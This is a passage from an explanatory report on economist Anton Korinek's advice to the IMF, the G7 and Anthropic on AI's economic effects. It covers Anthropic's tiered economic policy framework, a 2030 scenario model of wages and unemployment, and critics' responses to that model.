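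Georgieva expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade. That is close to Korinek's business-as-usual scenario and far below 18 percent. The staff estimates don't assume AGI, so they don't refute his AGI scenarios. The calm job market doesn't rule those scenarios out either, because in Korinek's model wages rise at first in all of them.

The IMF has since tried scenario planning itself, holding a workshop and planning exercise in December 2025. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho et al., 2026) presents lessons from it. Korinek had urged this approach in the IMF's magazine two years before the exercise, but governments and companies have used scenario planning for decades, so the IMF's use of it is weak evidence that the idea came from him. His influence is easier to see in research methods.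 IMF economists who tested language models on Article IV reports cited his guide to using AI in economic research.

### The staff's advice on taxing AI

The IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, which specialises in taxes and public spending, addressed AI in a June 2024 staff note. Its economists summarised their advice in an article that IPS republished as *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024). They opposed a special tax on AI because it would be hard to administer and could slow investment and productivity. Instead, they recommended reconsidering tax breaks that encourage companies to replace workers, and strengthening general taxes on capital income. They also called for better unemployment insurance and retraining.

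In their public finance primer, published 19 months after the IMF note, Korinek and Lockwood are also wary of special AI taxes on businesses, but they would turn to taxing consumption before capital income. The IMF note puts more weight on removing existing tax breaks.

The IMF publishes staff notes as their authors' views, so this one is not official policy either. Georgieva has nonetheless taken up its underlying concern, warning in October 2026 that AI could tilt the economy from labour towards capital (The Irish Times, *‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, 2026).

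### The G7 expert panel

Korinek also advised finance ministries through the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In 2024 the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up an expert panel on AI, chaired by Luis Videgaray of MIT, a former finance minister of Mexico. Korinek served on the panel with the economists Philippe Aghion and Hiroaki Miyamoto, the computer scientists Barbara Caputo and Michael Wooldridge, the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, and the technology policy specialist Tracey Forrest.

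The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues, 2024), covers growth, productivity, inequality, financial stability and cybersecurity. In slides about the report, Korinek (2025) listed ways for governments to support AI through research, education, infrastructure and finance, and urged them to use AI to improve public services. The panel's members acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial and Economic Policy Making* (2025) that their views and emphasis differed. They did not prescribe a single policy, and they expected G7 governments to choose different approaches to suit their laws and priorities.

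The ministers and governors received the report on 19 December 2024. They had asked for it, so Korinek reached them more directly than he could have through a magazine article. But there is no public record of a G7 government changing a tax, a budget or a regulation because of it.

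## Anthropic and other frontier AI companies

Korinek began advising Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, without pay in 2025 and took a job there in 2026.

### From adviser to employee

Anthropic announced its Economic Advisory Council on 28 April 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications*, the council would advise the company on how AI affects jobs, growth and society. It would also suggest new research for the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude in different occupations.

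Verdict names eight founding members: Korinek, Tyler Cowen, Oeindrila Dube, John Horton, John List, Ioana Marinescu, Tomas Philipson and Silvana Tenreyro. Hendrick counts ten in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*. Anthropic had said it would add members over time, which may explain the difference.

Korinek told Hendrick that he would advise on research and comment on Anthropic's assessments of AI's economic impact. He took no pay, to keep his independence as a researcher.

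In March 2026 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal research body on AI's effects on society, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Korinek took leave from UVA to join the institute's economics team and lead its studies of how transformative AI could change the economy. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the council, so it is unclear whether Korinek still sits on it. He has probably left, since an employee can hardly be an outside adviser.

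Korinek has kept his EconTAI affiliation. In June 2026 he gave a keynote at the Bank of England under the names of UVA, EconTAI and the Anthropic Institute. The slides, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), include a disclaimer that he did the research during his time at UVA and that the views are his alone.

### Anthropic's policy ideas before and after the hire

Anthropic was already using Korinek's work while he was an outside adviser. In October 2025 it published nine groups of policy ideas, many from its advisers and other researchers. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) credits Lockwood and Korinek with proposing the study of taxes on tokens, robots and digital services, and identifies Korinek as a council member. Marinescu proposed insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI, and Horton defended value-added taxes. GovAI's Sam Manning had co-written a plan to help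 displaced workers, which might start at about $700 million a year.

Anthropic called the tax idea "taxes on compute or token generation" and listed it for a moderate disruption, in which many workers lose jobs or income. That heading combines two taxes that Korinek and Lockwood would use at different stages, though the text under it follows their order, with consumer tokens taxed first and hardware later. Anthropic added that these taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profit. It presented none of the nine ideas as a definitive recommendation, although it had consistently argued for one of them, faster approval of data centres and their power supplies.

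The Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, by contrast, contains the company's own recommendations for the United States, arranged in three tiers according to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026).

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent | Investment accounts for everyone, which could hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; training grants; tax credits for firms that retain and retrain staff |
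| 2 | About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for hard-hit industries; payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possibly new taxes, a basic income and public funds that invest in AI |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The accounts belong in the first tier because they need years to grow and would do little for anyone who loses a job soon.

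Taxes on tokens and compute now appear only in Tier 3, alongside consumption taxes, in a list of options that Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate. The framework cites Korinek and Lockwood on the shift of income from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital, but it doesn't take up their advice to reform taxes before a crisis. Anthropic would have to pay the new taxes, so it benefits from waiting. But Korinek and Lockwood also wanted to delay compute taxes, so the change could reflect their reasoning. The framework lists no authors, and Korinek's part in it is unknown.

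In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also commits $200 million to research on which policies work and $150 million to an early-career fellowship programme.

The Windfall Trust, which publishes a newsletter on the economics of AI, was unsure how seriously to take the framework. Its *Brief #14* notes that the government would pay for most of the proposals, and suggests that Anthropic could show its commitment by giving the public shares when it lists on the stock market. It also criticises using unemployment as the trigger, because unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so hiring and labour force participation might reveal the damage earlier. Anthropic also wants governments to watch participation and wages, but unemployment remains its main test.

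### Steering technology

The framework cites two more of Korinek's papers. It cites Korinek and Suh for the possibility that output doubles while wages collapse. *Steering Technological Progress*, a 2026 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, argues that society should sometimes influence how a technology develops or how fast it spreads. That argument depends on how costly it is to compensate the people who lose out.

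Suppose a company can develop one of two tools. The first brings its owners $30 million and costs workers $20 million in wages, a net gain of $10 million. The second brings owners and workers $4 million each, a net gain of $8 million. If transfers were free, the first tool would be better, because owners could give workers $24 million, leaving workers $4 million ahead and themselves $6 million ahead. But if every dollar that reaches workers costs owners $1.50, because taxes are expensive to collect and discourage investment, then covering the workers' losses uses up the owners' whole $30 million, and the second tool is better for both groups.

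Anthropic applies the argument mainly to timing. At Tier 2 levels of disruption, it would support government rules and incentives that slow job losses, provided they cover every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors.

Steering the technology itself is harder, because it requires predicting which tools will help workers and which will replace them. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that his team was testing whether the company could do this. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

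At the same event, McCrory compared a token tax to a carbon tax, as a way to discourage excessive use of AI, according to the Chinese-language article *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026). This purpose goes beyond raising revenue and is close to the exception that Korinek and Lockwood made for taxes on technologies that replace workers.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek's main publication at Anthropic so far is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper with the Stanford economist Charles Jones, McCrory and two other colleagues. It models the US economy to 2030. Korinek's earlier model with Suh described what happens as machines approach the ability to do everything. The new model covers only cognitive work, and it includes the time that displaced workers spend looking for jobs, which the earlier one did not.

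The model starts with the share of all tasks that AI can affect and the share of those tasks for which people use it. In mid-2026 these were 14 percent and 10 percent, so AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks. In the extreme scenario they reach 50 and 60 percent by 2030, so AI is involved in 30 percent of tasks. The other main inputs are how much more productive AI makes each task, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, how many new tasks it creates for people, and how hard it is to change occupation.

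About 62 percent of American workers are in management, the professions, sales or office work, which the model treats as cognitive occupations. As AI takes over their tasks, some of them must look for other jobs, such as building or nursing assistance. Demand for workers in those jobs also rises. For example, if AI speeds up design and permitting, more construction projects can go ahead and builders' pay goes up.

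| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
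| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Despite the paper's title, even its extreme scenario falls well short of transformative AI as Korinek and Lockwood define it, because people in it still do about half of today's cognitive work and nearly all physical work.

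In that scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Suppose that without AI the economy would have produced 100 units in 2030, with 60 going to workers and 40 to capital owners. With AI, it produces about 132. Workers receive 45 percent of that, or about 60, and capital owners receive about 73.

The total stays steady, but a large share of it shifts from cognitive workers to other workers. Cognitive workers would have earned about 37 of the 60 units, and they lose 31 percent of that, or nearly 12. Other workers gain roughly the same amount. Compensating cognitive workers for their loss would cost about 9 percent of the larger GDP, which Korinek and colleagues compare to Social Security and Medicare combined. They know of no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. Clark was more hopeful in NPR's *A new Anthropic model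 seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), saying that such fast growth would give governments options that are unimaginable today.

The result for total labour income depends heavily on how quickly investors can supply new capital. If they are much slower than the main version assumes, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9 percent lower than without AI. If capital is unlimited at today's rate of return, average wages are 30 percent higher. A footnote describes a worse case for workers, in which AI is as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario but as disruptive as in the extreme one, and investors supply capital slowly. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would be without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the economic gain.

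Projected unemployment depends on another uncertain assumption, about how fast employers cut pay. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, cognitive workers' wages fall by 42 percent, but their unemployment rate is only 2.6 percent. If pay hardly moves, that rate reaches 24 percent.

Korinek and colleagues attached no probabilities to the scenarios, but in August 2026 they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected. The median respondent thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional, that people would use it for 40 percent of the work it could do, and that displaced workers would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Opinions varied widely. For example, 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent thought it never would.

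When the economists ran individual answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI. This is weak support for that scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and the economists took every input the survey didn't cover from the substantial scenario itself. The survey also measures public expectations, which may have little to do with what AI will do.

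The three scenarios barely differ before 2028, so today's calm job market is consistent with all of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving and spreading (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

### Criticism of the model

Before publication, 18 outside economists commented on a draft, among them Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT. Because of their comments, the model now allows returns to capital to rise and wages to differ between cognitive and other jobs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections that remain. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The model also doesn't follow individual workers, and it assumes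 that people who change occupation immediately earn the going wage in the new one, so it probably understates their losses.

Several reviewers thought AI might speed up research more than the model allows. In the model, faster research adds less than 1 percent to productivity by 2030, because laboratories still depend on physical work and because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound. Korinek has also studied this feedback in a 2026 paper with EconTAI's Basil Halperin and two others. In that paper, research can produce explosive growth.

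The economist Alex Tabarrok thought the paper too gloomy about compensation. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he welcomed the finding that a smaller labour share can leave total labour income unchanged, which is also the central point of one of his own papers. He extended the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required any transfer to workers as a whole.

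Tabarrok gave three reasons for optimism about the workers who lose out. First, some of the adjustment happens without anyone changing jobs, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, though he concedes that this does little by 2030. Second, governments could shift taxes from labour to consumption. When workers receive 45 percent of income, each dollar of tax shifted saves them a dollar and costs them about 45 cents in higher consumption taxes. Third, governments have paid out large sums quickly before, as when US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020.

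The tax shift follows the direction Korinek and Lockwood recommend, but it is a poor way to compensate cognitive workers because it would also help builders whose pay had risen by a third and would do nothing for an unemployed accountant with no wages to tax. Tabarrok accepts that unemployed people would still need payments. The 2020 benefits were temporary and less than a third of the 9 percent the extreme scenario calls for.

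### We Must Act Now

In July 2026, two months before the scenario paper, Korinek helped organise the public statement "We Must Act Now". The other organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal, his co-authors on the research agenda for transformative AI, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Buie-Moltz, more than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. They warned that AI could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and called for more research and preparation.

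The New York Times and Reuters covered it. Windfall Trust highlighted the signature of Acemoglu, a well-known sceptic about AI's economic effects. His estimate of the gains is slightly below the modest scenario. His support suggests that economists who disagree about the size of the change can agree that governments should prepare, but it doesn't show that they agree on what governments should do.

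### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Korinek's ties to other frontier labs are much looser, and he is not known to have held a post at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Staff from both companies co-wrote the 2023 white paper on frontier AI regulation with him. In 2024 he gave seminars at OpenAI and Anthropic. He also organised a conference in San Francisco on the economics of transformative AI, at about the time of the G7 report. In UVA Darden's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?*, he said Anthropic's chief executive and several senior people from OpenAI took part in the conference.

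The labs also compete for researchers. When Anthropic hired Korinek, it also hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, and Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI publishes its own economic research. One study found that 98 percent of OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex, in the previous month, compared with 17 percent of users at other organisations and 1 percent of individual users. OpenAI's researchers saw their colleagues' habits as a preview of how other companies would work. Windfall Trust doubted this, because OpenAI's staff get unlimited use of Codex and advice from the people who built it, and probably joined the company because they like AI.

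### Should economists work for AI companies?

Access to information is the main argument for doing this research inside a company. When Anthropic launched the institute, it said it has information that only builders of frontier systems can have, and promised to report it candidly. So far, the scenario paper is only modest evidence for this argument. Its starting figures for AI use come partly from Claude data, but Anthropic already publishes much of that data through its index, and IMF economists have used the index without joining the company. Many of the paper's other inputs come from government surveys and published studies.

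An employee may also be able to influence the company's decisions. Anthropic expects the institute's findings to affect how it acts, and Hitzig's job is to connect the economic research to model training. McCrory's attempt to steer AI towards helping workers would be an important test of that influence, but there is no public example yet of Anthropic changing a product because of its economists' work.

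In 2025, Korinek turned down pay from Anthropic to protect his independence. That reason is also a good argument against taking a job at an AI company, but he now works for Anthropic. An employer can influence research without altering results, by choosing the questions and deciding which papers to publish, and outsiders can't tell what it has held back.

The gloomy results don't settle the matter. A scenario in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed can't be comfortable for an AI company to publish, but it also has GDP growing by 15 percent a year, which could appeal to investors. The choice of inputs is more reassuring, because Korinek and colleagues based their starting value for the productivity gain on field trials and leading firms, even though conversations with Claude had suggested a gain about four times as large.

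Outsiders can also check some of the work. Anthropic published the main objections to the model, and Tabarrok reran it with the code behind the company's online tool. Such checks matter because the same economists advise governments. Jones, for example, co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Open code does not reveal unpublished findings, so a guaranteed right for Anthropic's economists to publish results the company dislikes would be a stronger safeguard. The institute's launch announcement does not include such a right.
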